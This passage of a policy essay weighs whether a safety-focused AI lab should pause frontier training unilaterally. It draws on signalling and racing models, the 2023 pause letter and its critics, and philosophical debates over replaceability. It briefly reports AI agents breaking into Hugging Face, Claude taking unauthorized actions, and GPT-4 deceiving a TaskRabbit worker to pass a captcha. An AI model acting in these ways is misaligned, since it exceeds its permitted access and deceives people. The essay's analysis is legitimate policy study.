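In Irving's version of a pause, the careful lab's capability researchers would move to alignment and products, as some of Anthropic's have during its training delay. A lab that did the same for longer would keep several of the advantages described above, though not all for the same length of time. The replaceability argument often overlooks this by treating a pause as though the careful lab would disappear.

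A paused lab would have plenty to study. *We're not ready*, a 2023 essay on pausing and safety frameworks, argued that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of the time, which were far weaker than those a paused lab would have now. But the lab's models would gradually become less like the ones that worried people. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, the best models elsewhere would handle tasks eight times as long after a year. The paused lab couldn't observe a problem in its own models if it appeared only in the newest ones.

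The lab could also study other developers' models. This year the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the frontier by about four months on average, and anyone with enough computers can examine their inner workings. As long as developers keep publishing such models, a paused lab's research need never fall much more than four months behind. The lab could also rent its rivals' best public models as research assistants. But it would lose access to a model stronger than anyone else's, which Plan C depends on.

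Some work would be hard to classify. Research that makes a model follow its user's intentions better often also makes it more useful, so a paused lab would have to decide which experiments break its rule. If it interpreted the rule too strictly, it would give up much of the safety research that the pause was meant to allow.

A paused lab's sales to businesses would probably hold up for only a few months. After that, the lab would have to fund its research from savings or donations, so a lab that expected to pause would do well to save money first.

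Its advice to governments would probably stay useful for longer. People who have trained a frontier model know how labs run their tests, where they cut corners and which rules they could evade, and that knowledge might stay current for a year or more. Their knowledge of the newest models' abilities would be out of date within months unless evaluators or government testers kept them informed.

If a careful lab paused, its influence through recruitment would fade fastest. Engineers who want to build stronger models would stop applying, so rivals would no longer lose them to the careful lab and would have less reason to match its practices. Alignment researchers might still join, and rivals could still use any safety techniques the lab published.

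A lab's lead shrinks during a pause if rivals keep working, but a short pause doesn't use up all of it. If leads don't compound, a lab twelve weeks ahead that stopped for six would still have six weeks of lead to use at the last moment. Alexander's claim that stopping now destroys Plan C is therefore right about a pause with no end date, but too strong for one that ends while the lab is still ahead.

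## A unilateral pause as a signal to governments, rivals and the public

If nobody copies a pause, the careful lab loses part of its lead and gains little time. The pause can still lower total risk if it makes a general slowdown likely enough. In the five-number model, the required chance ran from about 9% for a short pause to one third for an open-ended one. The no-response premise implies that the real chance is lower than required. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, likewise holds that a single lab's pause "would accomplish little". But seeing a leading company stop might change people's minds about the danger, and economists have a theory of when it should.

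### When an act is worth believing

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able applicants when everyone claims to be able. In his simplest example, education teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs able people 0.5 and everyone else 1. Employers pay 2 to workers they think are able and 1 to the rest. If they require 1.5 units as proof of ability, an able applicant spends 0.75 to earn 1 more, while anyone else would have to spend 1.5. Only able people then get the education, so employers can correctly treat it as a sign of ability.

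Any frontier lab can claim to fear a catastrophe. A pause shows that the lab is worried only if it costs more than the publicity and goodwill it would bring any lab. An unworried lab wouldn't pause at that price, but a worried lab would if it valued the expected reduction in danger at more than the difference. If the publicity and goodwill are worth $1 billion, a pause that costs $300 million doesn't show that the lab is worried, because an unworried lab would also gain from it. A pause that costs $8 billion makes sense only for a lab that values the reduction in danger at more than $7 billion.

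*V* depends on whether the lab believes both that AI is dangerous and that pausing would help. A lab that accepts the replaceability argument expects that a pause wouldn't reduce the danger, so its *V* is zero or negative, and it won't pause no matter how dangerous it thinks AI is.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways for a government to show that its threat is serious. It can sink costs, for example by moving troops to a border, which is expensive whether or not it fights. Or it can tie its hands by making a public promise, which hurts its leaders only if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this also makes war more likely.

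A lab loses more with each week it pauses, so a longer pause tells outsiders more about how serious the lab is. A published promise to stop if safeguards fall short makes it harder for the lab to go ahead without them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, see both effects in the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Because of the promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal that could have "galvanized action". They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway. Even before Anthropic dropped the commitment, though, they thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause.

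### What legislators, voters and staff would learn

Even a very costly pause shows only what a lab believes, and the lab could be wrong. Legislators who already think Anthropic's leaders are sincere but mistaken would learn how strongly those leaders hold their view. To judge the danger itself, they would still need tests that their own experts could check.

Observers would also have to rule out other explanations for the pause. A lab whose training run had failed could present the delay as a precaution, and a lab about to sell shares might want the attention. A lab might also hope to prompt a law halting frontier development, which would protect a leader's advantage but could also help a lab that was falling behind. A leader can answer this suspicion by pausing while its rivals are still free to catch up, because it then gives up the advantage the law would protect. Inspectors could answer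 the suspicion of technical trouble by confirming that training had been going well.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's framework required it to slow development of Astra once it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI also had repairs to make after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it was preparing to sell shares. An observer could explain the slowdown without supposing that OpenAI's leaders feared a catastrophe. The framework does appear to have limited their choices, although Axios reports that the company was rewriting it at the time.

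Voters might react more strongly than legislators, since people who can't interpret a test of an AI model's hacking ability can still understand a company giving up billions of dollars. But many would first notice the pause as a financial loss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%. People whose savings had fallen might blame the lab rather than the technology.

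A lab's staff can judge its motives best, because they know whether a training run was going badly. They also have to carry out the pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that angry capability researchers could break the pause from inside or leave to speed up a rival. It recommends giving them early warning, other projects or even several years of paid leave. A pause may instead encourage researchers who worry about safety to stay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems had recently left, as had two people who had earlier led safety or alignment teams there.

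### When a rival would stop too

Rival labs need to know whether the careful lab has really stopped, and whether stopping is now in their own interest. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that each keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. In the model, the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on the more advanced of the two technologies.

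Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% from then on if its rival stood still. The firm continues if that month carries a 1% chance of disaster, but at 4% it prefers to stop, provided its rival has stopped too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends by the point where the danger outweighs the gain. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and also have nothing to gain by continuing. In this setting, the premise that rivals won't respond to a pause is false, because one firm's stop leads the other to stop.

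The result weakens when firms are slow to discover that a rival has stopped. If discovery takes long enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. With fast enough detection the race always ends, but it goes on too long because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever, and either outcome is stable. If it is weak, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. A lab that has shown restraint to its own disadvantage might reduce its rivals' suspicion before the decisive moment. This is one reason for a lab to pause even when it expects nobody to follow the first time.

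The model's rivals are more responsive to a pause than real ones would be. The model assumes that firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, but a real rival that thinks the danger is small will see the careful lab's pause as an opportunity. It also assumes that a firm can't restart after pausing. A real lab can, so its rivals have less reason to treat the pause as final.

### Irving's conditional pause

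Irving's November 2026 design uses the lab's ability to restart. The lab announces that it has stopped frontier training, which it defines itself, and moves the affected staff to alignment and product work. It resumes training if nobody follows.

Irving thinks it is easier for a lab to stop on its own than to promise to stop if the others do, even though the promise would require nothing until every lab agreed. A lab that had made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do, while a lab that stops on its own has only its own decision to make. It also doesn't have to negotiate a definition of capability research with companies that organize their work differently. Irving would have the lab work with other companies and countries later to strengthen the definition and make it compatible with their work.

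An agreed pause needs much more preparation than a unilateral one. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops certain research. The other developers learn of the result and stop related work. They resume only after someone has analysed the problem and put precautions in place. For this to work, the developers have to trust each other's tests and agree on what counts as related work.

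Irving's design only postpones the problem of ambiguous evidence, because the lab still has to decide whether anyone has followed. Several labs slowed some of their work in 2026 for their own reasons. A paused lab could have read this as a response and stayed paused, or as unrelated and resumed. The lab could state in advance what would count as a response, such as a rival halting its largest training run by a certain date. Rivals would then also know the minimum they had to do to keep the lab from restarting.

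A lab that can resume gives up less by pausing, so its pause is less convincing. This loss, *k*, falls towards *B*, and rivals who expect the pause to end in three months may simply wait. Moving staff to product work reduces the loss further, and outsiders might suspect that the lab had just chosen a convenient moment to sell more of its existing products.

A failed pause could also make later ones harder to argue for. If a leading lab stopped for three months and nobody joined, opponents of the next pause would cite the episode. Someone who expects the danger to be much more obvious in a year therefore has a reason to wait. But by then the lab may have lost the lead that let it pause briefly without falling behind. With the invented numbers used earlier, a short pause would still be worthwhile unless all these objections together pushed the chance of a general slowdown below about one in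 eleven.

### How a first mover sets a norm

A pause could also change what others do without changing what they believe about the danger, even if everyone thought the lab had paused for publicity. Once one leading lab has stopped, a manager at another lab could propose the same thing without sounding eccentric. Employees could ask why their own company hasn't stopped, and regulators could base rules on an existing practice.

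Safety frameworks spread partly in this way. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted one since Anthropic published the first, and they trace parts of the laws of California, New York and the European Union back to them. But copying a framework takes little effort, so the spread of frameworks doesn't show that a pause would spread as easily. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's weaker policy as an excuse to weaken theirs.

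OpenAI's August pause is the nearest thing to a precedent for stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that it could guide later decisions, and that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting a fixed period.

OpenAI's pause also changed how Anthropic looked. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had halted some hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work until each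 team met set security criteria. Anthropic took these steps in response to its own incidents, so OpenAI's example probably didn't cause them, though it may have made them easier to announce.

### The signals of 2026 and the response

Labs and their employees also sent signals in 2026 that required less sacrifice than a pause. In the spring, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Officials noticed, and Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal office for information security, called for a German AI safety institute. But Anthropic kept training new models, and the companies that received this one were potential customers, so sceptics could call the decision marketing. Officials also had evidence beyond Anthropic's sacrifice, because companies with access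 could see what the model did. A lab that paused for fear of losing control of a future model could not offer such a demonstration.

The employee letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. According to Axios, all the frontier companies then adopted the mild word "pacing" and signed a letter of that name. When every lab takes the same position, nobody can tell from it which labs are worried. Governments also had reasons to hold back. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

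In his September call, Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Apart from admitting embedded evaluators, he proposed steps that depended on other people: shared limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis could therefore support the call without stopping any of their own work.

Others attacked it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". A pause would have shown his worry better than an essay could. Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a lab would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them, whereas badly paid evaluators with desks at Anthropic would eventually apply for jobs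 there. If he is right, the evaluators could not give rivals fast and reliable news that a lab had stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh's result requires.

Governments did little to slow anyone down. Amodei mentions two steps, the White House accord and the incident hotline with China, but neither limits how fast a lab may train its next model.

Some labs have slowed down, but none visibly in response to a rival. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and its 14-day wait at the end of November, so rivals have hardly had time to respond. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI gradually took over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

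This record fits the premise that a pause would draw no response, but it is only weak evidence for it. Letters and essays require little sacrifice, and the longer interruptions followed accidents that gave the labs other reasons to stop.

### Pausing first and then negotiating with China

If one American lab paused, the Chinese government would learn little about American intentions, because the other labs would still be racing. The AI Futures Project wants the whole country to send the signal by pausing. Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause first and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and it would then proceed slowly and look for ways to slow China down.

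Spence's condition helps explain why the pause comes before the talks. If both countries froze development tomorrow, the United States would keep its lead of several months, so Beijing could dismiss an American proposal for a joint freeze as a trick to stay ahead. If the United States stopped first, it would let that lead shrink, which a government interested only in winning would not do.

Beijing might still doubt that the pause was real. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Export controls would also make the pause a less clear signal. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation, and they may be necessary to make a long pause feasible. But Chinese officials would see that the United States had stopped its own labs while still trying to hold back China's, and might conclude that it only wanted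 to protect its lead.

The plan also leaves American negotiators with less to offer, since they would already have made the main concession. Carter restrained American arms sales in 1977 before his rivals had agreed to anything, and his talks with them failed, although he made so many exceptions that this is a poor test. Lifland's plan keeps the threat to resume, but Beijing would take it seriously only if American labs kept their teams together and their computers ready. The easier it was for them to restart, the less the pause would look like a sacrifice. Chinese labs would gain from every month of talks, so the negotiators would need a deadline.

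### Warning of catastrophe while continuing

People also draw conclusions when a lab doesn't pause. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported both the company's June call for a plan and its warning against unilateral slowdowns. Readers learned that the danger was serious and that Anthropic saw a reason not to stop alone.

Some people who think such warnings are sincere come to distrust those who give them. Vitalik thinks it is natural to wonder whether AI developers belong to a death cult after learning that they sincerely expect AI to threaten the world within a few years and are still building it at full speed. Karpf concludes, more mildly, that Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first. Amodei acknowledges that other critics accuse Anthropic of hype, which means they don't think the company believes its own warnings.

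A lab's decision to continue is weaker evidence that its warnings are insincere if sincere labs would often continue too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab means its warnings, and a 1% chance that an insincere lab would pause. If the observer expects 90% of sincere labs to pause, seeing the lab continue should lower the 50% estimate to about 9%. But an observer who knows that many sincere labs accept the replaceability argument might expect only 20% of them to pause. Seeing the lab continue should then lower the estimate only to about 45%, while seeing it pause would raise the estimate to about 95%.

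A lab that continues can keep much of its credibility with people who understand why it won't stop alone, but it will lose most of it with people who think a frightened company would stop. Explaining the argument to them may not help, because an insincere lab could give the same explanation just as easily. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't observe that belief, so they would have more reason to trust the promise if Anthropic named in advance the test results or incidents that would make it stop.

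## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the objection that others would go on

No frontier lab has tried a long pause alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and signed by thousands of people, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in March. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

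The institute also proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Policymakers would meanwhile work on setting up regulators, tracking large pools of computing power and establishing liability for harm caused by AI. Labs could continue other research and keep selling their existing models.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it after advising on the text. Other signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, economist Daron Acemoglu, three research scientists at DeepMind, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

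The letter called for every key actor to pause together. If they all did, no careful lab would hand its lead to a careless one, so critics using the replaceability argument had to assume that somebody would refuse. The pause also covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Labs that were behind could still train a model as strong as GPT-4, so even if everyone complied, OpenAI would lose some of its lead, but nobody could overtake it.

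### Who said that others would go on

Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, gave a similar reason for not signing in an interview published by Connecticut Public (2023): "The research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here." Schmidt claimed that a pause would help a rival, while Hinton's remark supports only the weaker claim that it would achieve nothing.

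The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the objection to companies. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) warned that those who agreed to pause "may fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree". He also thought that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a test and that AI's benefits were too great to delay.

Bill Gates mixed several objections. In *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, Pringle (2023) quotes him as doubting that "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges", which is close to the replacement premise. He also asked whether every country would agree to stop, a question about enforcement, and why anyone should stop at all, a question about the danger.

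Demis Hassabis later said that a pause by the signatories alone would have been useless, because the whole world, including China, would have had to stop, and nobody could have monitored that. He added that a long moratorium might make things worse, because chips would keep improving and after ten years a lone programmer might have as much computing power at home as a data centre has now. This second objection would apply even if every rival paused too, but it is much weaker against a six-month pause than against a ten-year one.

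Other well-known critics relied less on the argument that rivals would continue, or didn't use it at all. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought it impractical to ask labs to slow down while companies and countries were competing, but his main objections were that a pause would delay valuable products and that AI able to escape human control was decades away. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and thought it absurd to spend so much time debating extinction, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Sam Altman agreed with parts of the letter but objected to the design of the pause, complaining that the letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", Business Insider reported.

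Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. Pichai called the matter "sort of a collective action problem". In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. That explains why labs wouldn't stop individually. It is also a good reason for a rule that binds them all, which the letter asked governments to impose if the labs failed to agree.

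### How the organizers replied

Within days of the letter, the Future of Life Institute answered the objection that others would go on in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that six months was too short for others to catch up, that very few developers could train models beyond GPT-4, and that none of them would gain anything by building a system it couldn't control. The institute also believed that the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt pressure to compete, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

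The reply about catching up works only for a short pause. The letter asked for *at least* six months, and the institute admitted that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer". If the labs had extended the pause until those measures were ready, the institute's answer to Schmidt would have weakened every month.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the problem of Chinese competition "overhyped" in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, and said that technology lobbyists used it to block regulation. He argued that China had restrained its own technology companies more than the United States had, because the Communist Party was terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. In his view, each government could therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and the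 governments could negotiate afterwards. Amodei now gives much the same reason for thinking that China might limit its own development. But the Party could want firm control over Chinese companies and still want them to catch up with American ones, so its fear doesn't guarantee that they would have stopped at GPT-4.

Tegmark did not think a company could pause alone. In an interview reposted by AIPressRoom, he said that pausing would be "a disaster for their company" because rivals would outcompete it and someone unwilling to pause would replace its chief executive. Bengio likewise observed that less cautious companies had gained a competitive advantage since the launch of ChatGPT, and in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* he treated this as a reason for regulation that holds everyone to the same standard. These two leading supporters of the letter thus accepted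 much of what its critics said about competition, and disagreed with them mainly about whether governments could make everyone stop.

### What the labs and Musk did next

No major lab paused. In May 2023, Altman and several other leaders who had not signed the letter signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, Fortune (2023) reported. It didn't require them to stop anything. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace only in September 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

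The critics had been right that the labs would not agree. But Pichai and Hassabis ran organizations whose agreement the pause needed, so their refusals helped make the prediction come true. Tegmark had not expected an immediate pause either. He wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, and he credits the letter with prompting hearings in the Senate, though ChatGPT's popularity would probably have drawn politicians' attention anyway. A letter is a much weaker signal than a leading lab giving up its lead, so the labs' refusal in 2023 is little evidence of how they would respond to a real pause.

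Musk signed the letter and also started a new competitor. He announced xAI in July 2023, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded the rival start-up Inflection AI, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at this. Musk said he had signed "knowing it was futile" and wanted to be on record, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*. Tegmark said Musk wanted a pause but felt he had to "stay in the game" as long as there wasn't one.

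During the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports his answer that it was "just an open, non-binding letter". In that account, he signed shortly before incorporating xAI, but the incorporation papers are dated 9 March, almost two weeks before the letter.

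Wanting everyone to pause while refusing to pause alone is a consistent position, and it is roughly Anthropic's today. But Musk's signature is poor evidence that he held it. His company xAI had no model yet, so a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have held xAI back and would have given it time to catch up with OpenAI.

### Whether six months would have cost OpenAI its lead

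If only the signatories had stopped, there would have been little effect on frontier AI development, because the companies whose heads signed, such as the image-generation company Stability AI, were far from matching GPT-4 and had no lead to lose. The objection would be serious only if OpenAI had stopped while Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers continued.

The dates on which these rivals announced comparable models give a rough test:

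| Developer and model | Announced | Time after a six-month pause would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Ernie 4.0 | October 2023 | under 1 month |
| Google, Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | about 2½ months |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | over 5 months |

A pause that began on 22 March would have ended on 22 September, before any of these announcements. The announcements also rest on the companies' own comparisons with GPT-4, and Baidu's was a sweeping claim by its chief executive. If Google's counts as the first solid match, OpenAI would have restarted with about two and a half months of its lead left. Google would have had to work about 40% faster than it did to catch up by the day the pause ended.

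Labs often finish a model long before they announce it, so announcement dates can mislead. OpenAI held GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. If Google had Gemini Ultra working by September 2023, OpenAI would have been even with Google when it resumed work after a six-month pause.

On the other hand, the pause might have delayed OpenAI's next frontier model by less than six months. In April 2023 Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The Decoder (2023) pointed out that this contradicted a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley. If Altman was right, OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 during part of the pause anyway.

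So the institute was probably right that six months was too short for others to take the lead, though OpenAI could have lost most of its advantage. A twelve-month pause would have ended after both Google and Anthropic had matched GPT-4, so an objection like Schmidt's would have been much stronger, at least about American rivals.

OpenAI kept working throughout this period, so the events of 2023 don't show what would have happened if it had stopped. Google might have hurried to take its customers, or relaxed because nobody was pulling ahead. It is also unknown whether the new leader would have been less careful, or whether the US government would have acted after seeing OpenAI stop.

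### Whether anyone could have used the time

In September 2026 Amodei gave a different reason for rejecting the 2023 proposal. He wrote that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argued that models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment to prepare for later systems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If he is right, a pause would have been largely wasted even if every lab had joined it.

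He is probably right that a month of alignment research is worth more today. The agents that attacked Hugging Face let researchers study misbehaviour that GPT-4 could not have produced. But researchers could still learn more from GPT-4 than from bacteria. The institute noted that OpenAI's system card, the report on the model's abilities and risks, documented how someone could prompt GPT-4 to trick a TaskRabbit worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Altman also cited the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before releasing it as an example of taking time to study a model's safety, so at least one lab had found a use for six months.

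Amodei's objection also leaves out most of what the letter proposed. Governments can set up a regulator, train auditors and write liability rules without having a deceptive model to examine, and this work takes years however fast AI improves. His own 2026 plan relies on outside evaluators and common safety standards, which resemble the audits and shared protocols in the letter. Both might have been further along when he needed them if the work had started earlier. Six months would not have been enough to finish, and the labs might have made up some of the delay afterwards with better chips, as Hassabis feared, but the time would still have been useful.

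By Amodei's reasoning, a pause has become much more useful since 2023. It has also become harder for a leading lab to pause without losing its lead. In 2023, OpenAI was about nine months ahead of Google, judging by their announcements, whereas the leading American labs are now rarely more than a few months apart.

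## The moral defence that someone else would do it anyway

If the first four premises are true, a careful lab lowers the total risk of catastrophe by continuing. The permission premise adds that the lab may therefore continue. But the lab would still be building something it thinks might kill everyone, and a hired killer could also say that the client would have found someone else. Philosophers have debated this excuse for fifty years, often using weapons research as the example.

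### The scientist who would be replaced

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says that someone else will do it otherwise. Most people would dismiss the same excuse from a torturer, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

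A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover answers with a point from the philosopher David Lyons, that a proper description of an act must include everything that affects its results. Here, the act is taking such a job when an equally qualified colleague would otherwise take it, and if every scientist did that, nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. If a country in a nuclear standoff disarmed without considering how its enemies would respond, they might destroy it.

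Another objection is that leaving a sacrifice to others is unfair. Glover accepts this when someone stops helping to push a car, because the rest have to push harder, but not when someone stays at home on election day. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. Either way, the objection applies to a lab only after other labs have stopped, because until then they have made no sacrifice for it to exploit.

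Glover answers the scientist by looking for side effects of refusing. Someone who refuses the job can do useful research instead, slightly improves the moral climate among scientists, and can campaign against such weapons without looking hypocritical. Some effects also reinforce themselves, as when a party loses votes, looks weaker and then loses more. Glover admits that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers, the case for accepting may still be stronger. But a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, and a leading AI lab is much more like Russell than like the obscure scientist. Its refusal could influence rivals and governments, so the excuse depends heavily on the premise that a pause would draw no response.

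MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, offers a stronger defence. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her work saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. He imagines Sophie, who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. Someone else would have done the job if she hadn't, so she adds nothing to climate change, and her donations help people. MacAskill argues that everyone threatened by climate change would ask her to take the job if they knew all this.

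This fits AI surprisingly well. In the first example of the five-number model, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the careful lab continues and 20% if it pauses and nobody follows. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person is safer when the lab continues. Unlike a surgeon who kills one patient to give her organs to five, the lab isn't sacrificing some people for others.

But MacAskill's defence has limits. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger. His main historical example also fits a lab badly. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and reduced the harm the factories did by deliberately running them less efficiently than a replacement would have. A careful lab that wants to stay in front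 can't work slowly on purpose. It has to be at least as good as its rivals at building powerful AI, and make up for that with greater care.

The charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, promoted this idea in its career advice but later became more cautious about it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises that anyone who wants to be confident that a job has little impact because someone else would do it needs a much more detailed analysis. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already found a flaw in comparing a worker with a single replacement. The replacement leaves another job, someone else fills that one, and so on. If a keen chemist takes the weapons job that Glover's scientist refused, he may leave a post at another weapons laboratory, and the total amount of weapons research might hardly change.

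### George, Jim and integrity

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case closer to the careful lab's in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in chemical and biological weapons research, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much greater zeal. George would therefore do some good by accepting, as the careful lab is supposed to do by staying at the frontier.

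Williams thinks George has a strong reason to refuse. A utilitarian holds George as responsible for what the keen man would do as for what George does himself. Williams objects that this view separates George from his deepest convictions, because he would have to set them aside whenever other people's plans made that useful. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

Williams doesn't conclude that people should always refuse. In his other case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. As MacAskill points out, Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he objects that utilitarians make the decision look too easy. Jim's act has a large, immediate and nearly certain benefit, while George could only hope to slow a research programme a little. A careful lab has far more at stake than Jim,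 but its evidence that taking part would help is more like George's.

Glover is less sympathetic to refusal. He quotes Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which says that a brave person may have to let the lie come into the world but need not help it. Glover admires people who live by this principle but thinks it can be a bad guide to action, because someone else may suffer so that they can keep their hands clean. In a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*, an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

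MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but argues that many other controversial jobs don't violate a person's integrity. Suppose a climate campaigner feels she must not work for a petrochemical company, although her salary there could pay for projects that limit climate change. If she cares most about protecting people and the environment, MacAskill thinks her objection is mistaken and integrity requires her to revise it. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity than he would have by refusing.

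That reply works well for founders who sincerely believe that building AI makes it safer, since they are acting on their convictions, but it is much weaker for an employee who no longer believes this. Convictions can also change on the job. MacAskill accepts that people in lucrative careers may adopt their colleagues' values. To guard against this, he suggests that they announce their intentions publicly or sign a binding deed to give their money away. Shaya Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's strategy drifted suggests that labs run a similar risk.

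### When two people each do enough

An outcome is overdetermined when several people each do enough to cause it. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. The victim would have died if only one of them had fired, so neither man made a difference. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for the death. Two labs that each build a system capable of causing the same catastrophe could use this reasoning to excuse themselves.

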